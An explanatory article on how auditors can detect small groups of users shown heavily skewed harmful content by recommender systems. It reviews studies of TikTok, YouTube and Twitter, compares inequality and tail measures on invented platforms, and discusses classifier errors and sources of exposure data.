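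*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, with 49 healthy people. It analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered to them over one month, about 11,000 per person. According to the paper's figures, as reported in the newsletter article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, TikTok delivered 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting to the people with eating disorders. They also got more videos that openly promoted eating disorders.

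A 335% increase means more than four times as many dieting videos, but their share of a feed depends on the starting point. If these videos filled 1% of a healthy person's feed, they would fill about 4.4% of the feed of someone with an eating disorder. If they filled 0.1% of the healthy person's feed, the second figure would be about 0.4%. An average over the 91 participants would mean little, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people with eating disorders.

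In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) write that the skew in these results did not depend on which videos people had explicitly liked. People with eating disorders were only slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to be shown them. The two groups used TikTok about equally, so the difference did not come from heavier use.

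The review suggests that the system was responding to passive signals such as watch time, which would fit the feedback loops that Kalimeris and colleagues modelled. This does not rule out a role for the users' own behaviour, because watching dieting videos to the end is a signal even without a like. The review calls for better evidence on cause and effect, especially from studies that follow the same people for longer.

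In interviews for *Falling down the rabbit hole*, young people with eating disorders describe watching one TikTok video and then getting more and more like it. Researchers from Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne also interviewed 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. According to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* (February 2026), the participants described repetitive cycles of weight-loss and beauty content on TikTok and Instagram, but also found support and recovery material there. An auditor who counted every video about eating disorders as harmful would therefore include some that people with eating disorders find useful. The interviews don't provide exposure rates.

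### Searches in Amharic and Tigrinya

Later studies of YouTube found problems that depend on a user's language. For *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content* (2024), Nigatu and Raji interviewed 15 women who used YouTube in Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia. Between December 2022 and April 2023, they also collected the top 50 results for 31 harmless queries in Latin letters and 31 in the Ge'ez script. Sexual videos that broke YouTube's rules appeared for 19 of the Latin queries and 17 of the Ge'ez ones. The name of a children's show returned the most such videos, 12 among its 50 results.

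At about the same time, Google reported that only 9 to 10 of every 10,000 views on YouTube went to violating videos. That figure isn't directly comparable with the study's, because people don't watch all 50 search results. The researchers had also added queries to their list after seeing them as tags on sexual videos, which made hits more likely. Nigatu and Raji say they make no claim about how common the problem is. Their study shows that ordinary searches in one language can return bad results even when the global rate is very low. They did not run the same searches in other languages, so the study doesn't show how much worse the results are in Amharic than in English.

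Personalisation cannot explain these results, because the researchers searched without logging in and cleared their browsing data before every query. Weak moderation is a more likely cause. Some channels put the names of famous television shows in their descriptions to attract searches. Others hid explicit Amharic text behind harmless English, such as a description claiming the video was about microbes. Moderators and software that understand Amharic may help more here than changes to how YouTube personalises its feeds.

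Recommendations made the problem worse. When the researchers opened one of the sexual videos, some of the videos YouTube recommended were also sexual. In one example all of them were, and they all came from a single channel that YouTube had verified. Two of the women said YouTube had recommended sexual videos next after ordinary ones such as talk shows, and three described sexual or violent videos in Shorts.

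For *Into the Void*, Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues (2025) ran 219 health queries on YouTube in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya, which is spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea, and collected the top ten results for each. They also gathered 397 TikTok videos from late 2024. The results were not always in the language of the search, and most were dominated by nutritional and religious advice. Such advice may not break YouTube's rules, in which case it would not count toward the platform's violation rate. They estimate that 57.5 million people speak Amharic. Even if all of them use YouTube, they are less than 3% of its users, assuming it has at least two billion.

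The language studies looked at other content and did not record what individual people watched, so they can't show whether viewing of extremist channels is still as concentrated as in Chen and colleagues' 2020 figures.

### Which of these groups are small

The table compares the main results. Where an aggregate figure exists, it is the number someone might see without knowing about the group.

| Study and platform | Group | Size of group | Skew | Aggregate figure |
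|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, YouTube, watching | Heaviest viewers of extremist channels | 0.6% of participants | 80% of the time spent on these channels | 0.5% of videos watched |
| Chen and colleagues, YouTube, recommendations | Subscribers to alternative channels | 6% of participants | 53.1% of recommendations to these channels | 3.0% of videos watched |
| Bisbee and colleagues, YouTube, recommendations | People most worried about fraudulent ballots | One end of a scale, no fixed size | 2.9% of recommendations, against 0.9% for the least worried | Between the two |
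| Deccan Chronicle on Meta's study, Instagram, content seen | Teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | 19% of participants | 10.5%, against 3.3% for other teenagers | 4.7% |
| Griffiths and colleagues, TikTok, videos delivered | People with eating disorders | 42 of 91, by design | 335% more dieting videos | Not meaningful for this sample |
| Nigatu and Raji, YouTube, search results | People searching in Amharic | Under 3% of users | Up to 24% of results for a harmless query | 0.09–0.10% of all views |

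The clearest example of a small group is the 0.6% who did most of the extremist viewing. It is also the only group in the table that researchers defined by the exposure itself, so its members were bound to look extreme. Subscribers to alternative channels and people who search in Amharic are also small groups. People with eating disorders are probably a small minority of TikTok's users, but the study's sample was not designed to measure their share.

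Meta's group is large, at 19% of teenagers. Almost any random sample of a few dozen users would include some of its members, and an auditor who asked the right survey question could find the gap without special methods. The study therefore doesn't prove that platforms hide extreme skews in tiny groups, although such a skew could exist within the 223.

The highest feed exposure rate for any group in the table is 10.5%, far below the 60% on the imaginary platform B, partly because each of these rates is an average over a group. The calculation from the YouTube data suggests that extremist channels could have made up about a third of some people's viewing, but much of that viewing did not come from recommendations.

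### The dispute over low average exposure

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review article in Nature, that public debate has exaggerated how much harmful material people see on social media. They say the average user sees little false or extremist content, and that most of it is seen by a small fringe that mostly seeks it out. Their evidence includes the YouTube study by Chen and colleagues, which Nyhan also co-wrote.

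Budak and colleagues make a strong case that average exposure is low, at least for the United States. Many news stories repeated Facebook's report that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but far fewer people heard that these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues also cite a study of Twitter in which 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and another in which 1% accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. They write that 6.3% of YouTube users were responsible for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels, but this figure needs care because its source, a study by Chen and colleagues, gives 0.6% for viewing time and 1.1% for views.

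The claim that people mostly seek the material out rests on several kinds of evidence. Viewers of extremist YouTube channels often subscribed to them or arrived through outside links, and tended to have expressed hostile attitudes years earlier. When the far-right site Parler went offline in January 2021, its users went to similar sites, so their overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the ranked feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did, but more from politically like-minded ones.

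This evidence is weaker for the tail than for the typical user. The experiment's main results are pooled effects, so a ranking that reduced untrustworthy content for most people could still have increased it for a few. A subscription shows someone wanted a channel at some point, but recommendations may have led them to it. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback loops make it hard to separate demand from the effect of algorithms. They also say controlled experiments have found effects of recommendations, and that the problem may have been worse before the platforms made changes.

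Bisbee and colleagues had already called their findings a "cautionary brake" on the growing consensus that algorithms matter little. In their study, people who doubted the election got more videos about fraud even though they couldn't choose what to click. Bisbee and colleagues thought this might have helped keep the sceptics interested. But they also describe eight extra videos in 410 as a small difference, and expect that people would still have found such material without a recommender. The two papers differ less on the size of the effect than on how much a small effect matters when it reaches the people most likely to believe the content.

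Several of the cases above fall outside the dispute. Budak and colleagues restrict their argument to false and extremist content and say they are not assessing harm to mental health, so the Instagram and TikTok studies neither support nor refute it. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. They expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content, partly because platforms spend less on moderation there and detection software works less well in some languages. The Amharic study found this kind of weakness, though for sexual content. The woman who searched for a religious song had not been looking for the sexual content she got.

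Although average exposure is low, Budak and colleagues want platforms to answer for exposure in the tails, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest, and to publish measures of that exposure. They also want outside researchers to have access to platform data, under privacy protections, and to run experiments with the companies.

When a company finds a small group of users who see heavily skewed content, its response should depend on how they reach that content. If recommendations keep them there, changing the ranking should help. If they arrive through subscriptions and outside links, as many did on YouTube in 2020, a new ranking may change little, and it would make more sense to review which channels the platform hosts and pays.

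## Choosing measures that show the tail

To publish exposure in the tail, meaning among the users with the highest exposure rates, platforms have to choose a measure. Most of the candidates come from research on income inequality. Four of them clearly separate platform B from platform A but would barely detect a smaller group. Two of those four can also give their worst score to a platform that has no small group.

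### Four measures on four platforms

On platform A, every user has a long-run exposure rate of 1%. On platform B, 1% of users have a rate of 60% and everyone else has a rate of 0.4%. We use long-run rates because in a single day's 200 items, chance alone makes some users look more exposed than others.

The share held by the top 1% is the easiest measure to explain. An analyst sorts users by exposure rate, adds up the street fights that the top 1% see, and divides by the total. On B, this is 1,200,000 of 1,992,000, or 60.2%. On A, any 1% of users see 1% of the total.

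The mean of the worst 1% is the average exposure rate of those same users, which is 60% on B and 1% on A. Banks apply the same calculation to their losses and call it expected shortfall. When everyone sees the same number of items, the two measures are linked by

share of the top 1% = 0.01 × mean of the worst 1% / overall mean.

They nearly coincide on B only because the overall mean happens to be about 1%.

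The Gini coefficient compares every user with every other user. If x is a user's exposure rate and n the number of users, then

Gini = sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs (i, j) / (2 × n² × mean of x).

Two users picked at random on B have a 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% chance of coming from different groups, in which case their rates differ by 59.6 points. The average difference is therefore 1.18 points. Dividing this by twice the mean gives 1.18/1.992 = 0.59.

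The Atkinson index has an adjustable parameter, ε, which sets how much inequality matters:

Atkinson = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / mean of x.

At ε = 0.5, this means averaging the square roots of the exposure rates and squaring the result. On B, the average square root is 0.01 × 7.746 + 0.99 × 0.632 = 0.704, its square is 0.495, and the index is 1 − 0.495/0.996 = 0.50. The Gini and Atkinson indices both range from 0 to 1 and are zero on A.

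Two more imaginary platforms, each with a million users, make a harder test. On platform C, 60% of users never see a street fight and the other 40% have an exposure rate of 2.5%. On platform D, the small group is only 0.1% of users. Its exposure rate is still 60%, and everyone else's is 1%.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1% | 1.0% | 1% | 1.06% |
| Share of the top 1% | 1% | 60% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
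| Mean of the worst 1% | 1% | 60% | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 1% | 60% | 2.5% | 60% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Atkinson index at 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Users above 30% | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Nobody on C has an unusual feed by any ordinary standard, yet C has the highest Gini and the highest Atkinson index of the four. D has a thousand people at 60%, and its indices are close to zero. So an auditor who relied on either index would investigate C, not D.

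The mean of the worst 1% also does fairly badly on D, because nine tenths of the "worst" users there are ordinary ones, who dilute the average. Publishing the mean at several cut-offs, such as the worst 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, fixes this. A count of users above a threshold works too and is easier to understand, but if the threshold is 30%, the count misses a group at 29%.

Some standard summaries fail even on B. For example, economists often divide the 90th percentile of incomes by the 10th. On B, both percentiles are 0.4%, so the ratio is 1, as it is on A.

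A platform can also improve its score on measures of relative inequality by making things worse. Suppose B raises the exposure rate of the 99% from 0.4% to 5%. The Gini drops from 0.59 to 0.10 and the share of the top 1% drops from 60% to 11%, although nobody sees fewer street fights and almost everyone sees many more. The mean of the worst 1% stays at 60%. Relative measures can also stay the same when exposure falls. If every exposure rate on B fell to a hundredth of its value, the top 1% would still hold 60% of the total, but their feeds would contain only 0.6% street fights. The share of the top 1% is useful for describing concentration, as in the YouTube figures for extremist channels, but it is incomplete without an absolute rate.

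### Benefits and harms

Platform C has a high Atkinson index because 600,000 of its users see nothing from the category. The index gives extra weight to people at the low end, which makes sense for income, job adverts or useful information, because an analyst should worry about the people who get the least of these. It makes less sense for street fights, since seeing few or none of them isn't a problem for users.

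Raising ε makes this worse. When ε is 1 or more, the index equals 1 if any user has an exposure rate of zero, and most users have a rate of zero when the material is rare.

The usual interpretation of the index also fails. In *Fairness Through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) describe how LinkedIn used the index to judge changes to its site. They treat it as a discount, so a person who dislikes inequality values a metric with total T at only T × (1 − Atkinson). To find someone's ε, they ask that person to imagine running a company heading for a million sessions a week, with half of the users accounting for 95% of them, and to say how many sessions they would give up to bring the 95% down to 70%. By their formula, someone with an ε of 0.5 would accept a weekly total as low as 750,000 sessions in exchange for that reduction.

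If the items on platform B were job adverts, the same person would accept half as many views in exchange for an equal distribution. That trade-off doesn't apply to street fights, because fewer views are better however they are distributed.

An analyst could adapt the formula to give high exposure rates extra weight by averaging the squares of all the rates and taking the square root. The result is 1% on A, 6.0% on B, 1.6% on C and 2.1% on D. Someone who thinks harm grows with the square of the exposure rate would therefore find B as bad as a platform where everyone is at 6%. This ranking looks more reasonable than the Gini's, but squaring is an arbitrary choice. The means of the worst 1% and 0.1% require no such assumption and are much easier to explain to a regulator.

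### Inequality tests at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's use of the Atkinson index is still the best model for how a company could monitor its tail, even though it measured benefits. Like most large platforms, LinkedIn tests changes by giving the new version to one random set of users and the old version to another. Comparing the averages of the two sets gives only a pooled effect, so Saint-Jacques and colleagues also calculated the difference between the sets' Atkinson indices, and its standard error, to tell real changes in inequality from chance. The index depends only on sums of powers of each user's metric, so computers can calculate it in parallel, and LinkedIn ran it on all of the several thousand experiments it had conducted over the previous year. Each month, a team picked the experiments with the largest effects on inequality in either direction and met the people who had designed them. When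 inequality had risen, the team usually recommended looking for the groups responsible, for example by country or by how well connected people were.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that changes with no effect on average often affected inequality. Engineers often intend a change to be neutral, such as an infrastructure update or a promotion of one feature that shouldn't hurt the others. In one such promotion, the averages for the rest of the site did not fall, but engagement became more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. The designers often had not intended these effects, good or bad. For instance, changes that made the site faster or more reliable tended to help the least active members most, perhaps because those members had slower phones and connections.

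The team also found that an experiment that leaves out some users can give the wrong result. Suppose a test includes only moderate and heavy users and makes the moderate users more active. Inequality falls among the participants, but it may rise across the whole site because the moderate users have moved further ahead of the light users, who weren't in the test. LinkedIn corrects for this by combining the experimental results with data on everyone else. Auditors of harmful content should watch for the same problem, because they can learn little about a tail made up of new accounts or teenagers from a test that excludes those users.

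LinkedIn used the Atkinson index to measure engagement, such as visits and job applications, not exposure to particular content. A company could run the same monthly review on exposure, replacing the index with the mean for the worst 0.1% of users. It would need a label for every item, which LinkedIn did not need to count visits.

None of the measures in the table depends on who is in the tail, so they would all stay the same if a ranking change brought 10,000 people on platform B down to 0.4% and moved 10,000 others up to 60%. To notice the switch, the company would have to compare the same people before and after the change, or compare groups.

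### Twitter's comparison of measures

*Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) tested seven measures of this kind on data from Twitter, where most of the researchers worked. For each of more than 100 million accounts that posted in August 2021, they counted how often other users saw, liked, shared or replied to its posts. A post counted as seen if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second.

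The distributions were extremely unequal, with a Gini above 0.95 and a top 1% share above 70% for every type of interaction. This made the ratios nearly useless. For every interaction except being seen, the bottom 20% of authors had received none, so any ratio with their share as the denominator was undefined. The Gini and Atkinson indices were stable, but the researchers rated them hard to interpret because a change of 0.02 doesn't correspond to any number of people. The share of the top X% performed best because it was stable, easy to explain, and clearly different between distributions. Its one weakness was that it can't be calculated for the whole platform from the figures for separate groups.

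The researchers then used the measures to find which parts of the recommender produced the inequality. Posts from accounts a reader followed were spread more evenly over authors than posts Twitter suggested from other accounts. The suggestions were especially unequal among authors with small followings, a few of whom got many views from them while most got very few. An auditor of exposure could split the tail by source in the same way, for instance to see whether people at 60% get their street fights from subscriptions, searches or suggestions.

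An outside team did a smaller version of this. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* reports a Gini of 0.72 for the number of posts that participants' friends published and 0.83 for the number that Twitter showed participants. The uncertainty ranges overlap a lot (0.56 to 0.87 and 0.59 to 0.99), but the design is good because it compares the posts the recommender displayed with the posts it could choose from.

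Neither study measures inequality among readers, which is the main concern here and can change independently of inequality among authors. If ten thousand channels each post one street fight video and each video gets the same number of views, there is no inequality among the authors, but all of the views could still come from the same 1% of readers. Lazovich and colleagues also warn that their measures suit quantities where less inequality is clearly better, and that the measures can't replace comparisons between groups.

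### The gap between groups

When an auditor has a group in mind, the obvious measure is the gap between the group's mean exposure rate and everyone else's. For the small group on B, the gap is 59.6 percentage points and the ratio of the two rates is 150. Reporting both is useful because a ratio of 10 could mean 50% against 5%, or 0.01% against 0.001%, and the ratio is undefined when the comparison group's rate is zero.

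With many groups, someone has to combine the gaps. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, use two formulas. One is the average distance of the groups' means from the midpoint of all the groups' means. The other concentrates on the extremes:

worst-case gap = 1 − lowest group mean / highest group mean.

For B's two groups, the first formula gives 29.8 points and the second gives 0.99. For harmful content, the second formula has the same problem as the ratio, because it can be close to 1 even when every group's exposure is tiny.

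How much a gap reveals also depends on how the group is defined. Suppose teenagers are 10% of B's users and make up half of the small group. Then the mean exposure rate is 3.4% for teenagers and 0.7% for everyone else. That gap would deserve attention, but it gives little indication that 5,000 teenagers have an exposure rate of 60%. The auditor would find them by calculating the tail measures for each group.

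Many companies don't record race or religion, and collecting such data may be illegal or intrusive. A measure like the Gini doesn't need that data, but in theory it can't substitute for measuring gaps between groups. Ghosh and colleagues show this with an example of six people in two groups. Swapping the amounts that two of them receive removes the gap between the groups but leaves the Gini at 0.25. Moving resources within the groups lowers the Gini to 0.21 without changing the gap.

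In practice, inequality between individual authors and gaps between groups may still be related. Ghosh and colleagues examined 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 Americans whose accounts had been matched to voter records. For each day, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were distributed among authors and how large the gaps were by gender, race and age. Days with more inequality also tended to have larger average gaps, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for single traits and 0.78 for pairs of traits such as race and gender. The correlation was weaker for the worst-case gap and not significant for political affiliation alone.

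These correlations only weakly support using the Gini as a substitute. One author's hugely popular tweet raises both the Gini and the mean of that author's group on the same day, so some correlation would appear even if Twitter treated all groups alike. The result for political affiliation also suggests that a general inequality measure might not react to a partisan skew.

### Distance from a user's past interests

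To find people like the niche film viewers who get blockbusters, an auditor needs a measure that compares a feed with the person's own history. Steck (2018) developed one at Netflix in *Calibrated Recommendations*. A set of recommendations is calibrated if it contains each type of film in the same proportion as the user's viewing history. Someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70% romances and 30% action films.

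Recommenders optimized for accuracy tend to miss this target. If a system has only the 70/30 split to work from, guessing "romance" every time is right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion is right 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time. The most accurate list therefore contains no action films. Steck shows that this can happen even when the system also has data on which films are popular. In a MovieLens dataset, the most popular film of a genre was only about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. Since this user is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film, they are more likely to choose the tenth most popular romance than the most popular action film.

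To measure the mismatch, Steck uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of proportions. If p is the share of a genre in the user's history and q its share in the recommendations, then

distance = sum over genres of p × log(p / q′), where q′ = 0.99 × q + 0.01 × p.

The small correction in q′ prevents division by zero. The distance is 0 for a calibrated list and, with natural logarithms, about 1.13 for the list with only romances.

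Steck chose this formula because its value rises sharply when a minor interest disappears. Cutting a genre from 2% to 1% raises it much more than cutting one from 50% to 49%. That suits a film service, but for harmful content the formula again gives too little weight to increases. If street fights rise from 1% of a person's history to 60% of the feed, the distance is 0.84. If they fall from 60% to 1%, it is 1.82. Steck mentions the Hellinger distance as an alternative, which is the same for both changes. An auditor who cares about one category can subtract the old exposure rate from the new one, which gives +59 points in the first case and −59 in the second.

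Calibration also has a more basic limit. If the 10,000 people on B already have a history of 60% street fights, their feeds are perfectly calibrated, even if earlier recommendations created that history. The choice of history therefore matters, because a record from before the person joined the platform, or from their first weeks on it, is less likely to reflect the recommender's influence than last month's viewing.

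Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers on calibration in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey with the same title as Steck's article. They note that old interests may no longer be relevant, and that calibrating to a one-sided history can make recommendations less varied. Only one of the papers tested calibration on a live service, where it led the recommender to show less popular items more often without reducing the click rate. Researchers have also tried many other distances. In one comparison of 57 of them for film recommendations, four little-known ones consistently did best, but that doesn't settle which distance is best for finding a tail.

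Most of this research measures skew for each user but reports only averages, which can hide large skews that affect few users. Steck, for example, calculates a distance for each user and then averages over all users. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach criticise the whole literature for reporting such averages, because calibration may make recommendations worse for some people while the average improves. *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) calls a recommender unfair if the distance differs between groups of users. An auditor can go further and take the mean of the largest 1% of distances, which doesn't require dividing users into groups.

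### Arguments about worst-case evaluation

Researchers have begun to argue for evaluating recommenders and search engines on the whole distribution of scores. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) point out that an average need not describe any real person's experience. They compare two pairs of search systems, scored from 0 to 1 on each query. In the first pair, the means differ by a statistically significant 0.003, but no query's score changes by more than about 0.04, so users would probably notice nothing. In the second pair, the means differ by 0.06, which is not significant, yet differences on single queries range from −0.6 to 0.4. A developer who checked only the means and the significance test would see no reason for concern about the second pair.

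They recommend plotting the distribution and reporting the median and other percentiles beside the mean. Their own example reports only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which are not enough to find small groups, since all three are 0.4% on platform B. The plot might not help much either, because 1% of users form a bump that is easy to overlook at the edge of a chart.

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, argues on ethical grounds that developers should report how a system performs for the people it serves worst, as well as its mean score. Judging a system by its mean score assumes that a gain for one person makes up for an equal loss to another. Diaz contrasts this with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favors the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off. Librarians' codes of ethics, which emphasize equal access, are closer to Rawls's principle.

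The simplest way to measure the tail is to compare systems' lowest scores, but nearly every system fails completely for somebody. In a 2021 search competition, 83% of the entries tied on this measure. Diaz therefore prefers a rule called leximin, which compares the worst-served users of two systems, then the second worst if there is a tie, and so on. Leximin ranked the systems quite differently from the mean, with one falling from 6th place to 36th.

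For harmful exposure, leximin would start with the most exposed person. On a platform with a billion accounts, that is likely to be a very unusual user, a content moderator or a bot. Diaz concedes that the rule is not statistical, and suggests smoothing it by averaging over a number of neighbouring users. If that number is 1% of all users, leximin first compares the mean exposure of the most exposed 1%, which an auditor can estimate from a sample.

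Diaz also shows why the Gini is unsuitable here. Compared rank by rank, four people with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 are all better off than four people with 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, but the second group gets a better Gini score because its scores are slightly more equal.

There are good objections to worst-case measures. Taken literally, the difference principle would reject a change that helped 99% of users a lot and hurt the worst 1% slightly. If a single video is enough to do harm, as with a convincing scam, platform A is worse than B, but every tail measure ranks B as worse. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that distributions are harder to interpret than one number and take more computing time to calculate reliably, and they want every report to keep the mean. A company with a dozen measures can also publish whichever one looks best. Fixing the measures and cut-offs before seeing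 the data would prevent this. Researchers are still working on such measures. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026), for example, covers fairness between individual users.

### When the labels are wrong

Every measure so far requires knowing which items are street fights. With billions of items, software has to do most of the labelling, and when the content is rare, even a good classifier's flags are often wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of street fights and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Of 100,000 items on platform A, 1,000 are street fights, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 990 of the other 99,000. Only 48% of its 1,890 flags are right, and the measured exposure rate is 1.89% when the true rate is 1%.

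On platform B, the same classifier gives a rate of 54.4% for the small group and 1.36% for everyone else. The mean of the worst 1% is therefore only slightly too low, but false flags in ordinary feeds inflate the total, so the top 1%'s share of that total falls from 60% to 29%. This is another reason to prefer absolute rates in the tail.

Classifier errors are more dangerous when they differ between groups. Many classifiers learn mostly from English examples and may do worse in other languages. In the invented example below, English and Amharic speakers have the same true exposure rate, but the classifier makes Amharic speakers look almost three times as exposed.

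| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Street fights that the classifier catches | 90% | 60% |
| Other items that it wrongly flags | 1% | 5% |
| Measured exposure rate | 1.89% | 5.55% |
| Street fights among 1,000 flagged items, checked by hand | 476 | 108 |
| Street fights among 5,000 unflagged items, checked by hand | 5 | 21 |
| Corrected exposure rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |

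Errors can also hide a real skew. If the classifier caught only 20% of street fights in Tigrinya and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other items, a true exposure rate of 5% would show up as 1.5%, below the figure for English. Catch rates can be even lower, as they were for Meta's screening tools in its study of teenagers on Instagram.

The last three rows of the table show how to correct the figures. In each language, the auditor draws a random sample of flagged items and another of unflagged items, and people who speak the language label them by hand. Then

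corrected rate = share flagged × share of flagged items that are real + share unflagged × share of unflagged items that are real.

For Amharic, this is 5.55% × 10.8% + 94.45% × 0.42% = 0.60% + 0.40% = 1.0%, with a sampling error of about ±0.2 points. Most of that error comes from the unflagged items, even though the auditor checks five times as many of them, because each of the 21 street fights found there stands for about 19 others. Checking only the flagged items would take less work but would miss 40% of the street fights.

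The auditor can also start from the classifier's error rates, if they are known:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

This also gives 1% for both languages, but when the content is rare, small mistakes in the assumed error rates can change the result a lot. If the auditor believes that the false-flag rate for Amharic is 4.5% when it is really 5%, the corrected rate is 1.9%. Using the English error rates for Amharic gives 5.1%. The auditor therefore needs a separate hand-labelled sample for each group to estimate the classifier's error rates.

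Correcting the average of each language still doesn't make the tail reliable. Suppose 2% of the users on platform A fill half their feeds with boxing, and the classifier mistakes 80% of boxing videos for street fights. These mistakes make up only 0.8% of all items, so the classifier's overall false-flag rate looks as low as before. But the boxing fans now have measured exposure rates of about 40% and fill the worst 1%, even though the platform has no small group of heavily exposed users. The auditor needs a separate hand-labelled sample from the feeds of users who appear to be in the tail. This removes false members of the tail but can't find real ones the classifier missed, so it also helps to check some feeds from users who seem at risk for other reasons.

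Labelling people causes similar problems. Ghosh and colleagues warn that software for inferring users' demographic traits can be less accurate for some groups than for others, and that using its results carelessly can make a disparity worse. Even rare errors can distort measurements for a small group. If software correctly labels all 10,000 members of B's small group but also labels 1% of everyone else as members, nearly half of the people it labels as members are not, and the group's measured exposure rate drops from 60% to about 30%.

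## Obtaining data on what users were shown

To calculate any of these measures, an auditor needs a table listing each user's exposure rate. Hardly anyone outside the companies has one. An auditor can try to build it from company logs, volunteers' feeds or test accounts, which the auditor sets up to record what the recommender offers them.

An auditor looking for a group that makes up 1% of users or less needs records that keep each person's items together and cover enough people to include some of the group. The records must also list what the recommender showed, because clicks leave out everything a person scrolled past. The table shows whether four sources meet these requirements, assuming 1,000 people for the two that depend on volunteers.

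| Source | Members of a 1% group | What it records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | All of them | Whatever the company chose to store | Parts of the app without logging; outsiders rarely get access |
| Panel with a browser extension | About 10 | Items on the pages people open | Phone apps; people who decline |
| Donated histories | About 10 | Usually what people watched | Items they skipped; people who decline |
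| Test accounts | None, only imitations | Everything the account sees | Real users, and how many of them behave like the account |

### Company logs

A company's logs cover all of its users, including people who would never volunteer for a study. On a platform with a million users, a 1% group is 10,000 people, which is plenty for any of the measures. But engineers design logs to help them run and improve the product, so they may lack data that an auditor needs.

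*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited a mobile news app using the operator's logs from January to June 2026. The data covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks. Park distinguished the topics users said they wanted from the ranked lists the recommender made for them each day, and from the articles they opened.

For 11,440 clicks, the logs contained a recommendation list for the same user and day. Only 11.29% of these clicks went to an article on the list. Lists drawn at random from all the articles the app recommended that day would have matched 9.13%. Readers reached most articles in other ways, and headline modules alone accounted for 65.4% of clicks. Exposure rates calculated from the recommendation lists would therefore have missed most of the places where people found their news. Even for articles on a list, the logs don't record whether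 they appeared on the user's screen, or whether the app made the list before or after the click.

Measuring exposure by clicks instead would have made the recommended news look much less varied than it was, because the most common category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks.

The app was also too small for a study of the tail. One per cent of its users is 16 people, and the logs contained only about three recommendation lists per user over the six months. Only 251 users had enough records of every type for Park's strictest comparisons, and 1% of those is two or three people. Users with little data also tend to look extreme. The third of users whose clicks differed most from their stated interests had a median of two clicks, compared with eight for the third whose clicks differed least.

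Getting permission to use the data is harder than running the analysis. A full rerun took about 20 minutes on a desktop-class machine, but only authorised staff could see the raw logs. The operator can't release them because the times at which someone read the news could identify that person. Park published the code and summary tables, so outsiders can check the method but not the result. On a large platform, the company would also decide which parts of the app to log and how long to keep the records.

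### Panels with browser extensions

A panel is a group of real users who let researchers record what they see. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube study, the browser extension captured even the recommendations that people ignored. But the study had 1,181 participants, and 1% of them is only 12 people. Bisbee and colleagues had 361 participants, so a 1% group would have had three or four members, and a 0.1% group would probably have had none.

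Browser extensions also miss what people see in phone apps. Suppose a member of platform B's small group sees 40 items a day on a laptop, none of them street fights, and 160 on a phone, three quarters of them street fights. This person's exposure rate is 60%, but the extension would record 0%. The error is worst for people who use a laptop for work and a phone in bed, and for teenagers, who may rarely use these services in a browser.

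Recording what a phone app shows is harder. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit through TikTok's app in which the researchers had to intercept network traffic. They could do that on their own devices, but volunteers may reasonably refuse to let a university do it on theirs.

Most of the cost of collecting data with a browser extension comes from recruiting and paying participants and maintaining the software. TikTok changed its web page's structure several times during the two months Mosnar and colleagues collected data. Such a change can stop an extension from reading the page, and if nobody notices, the missing items may look like a drop in exposure.

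### Donated histories

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Researchers can ask volunteers to request this copy and share it with them, a practice called data donation. The copy can cover phone use. It also includes data from before the study, when people could not have changed their behaviour because researchers were watching. This may be the only source of a long enough history for an auditor to compare a person's feed with their earlier interests.

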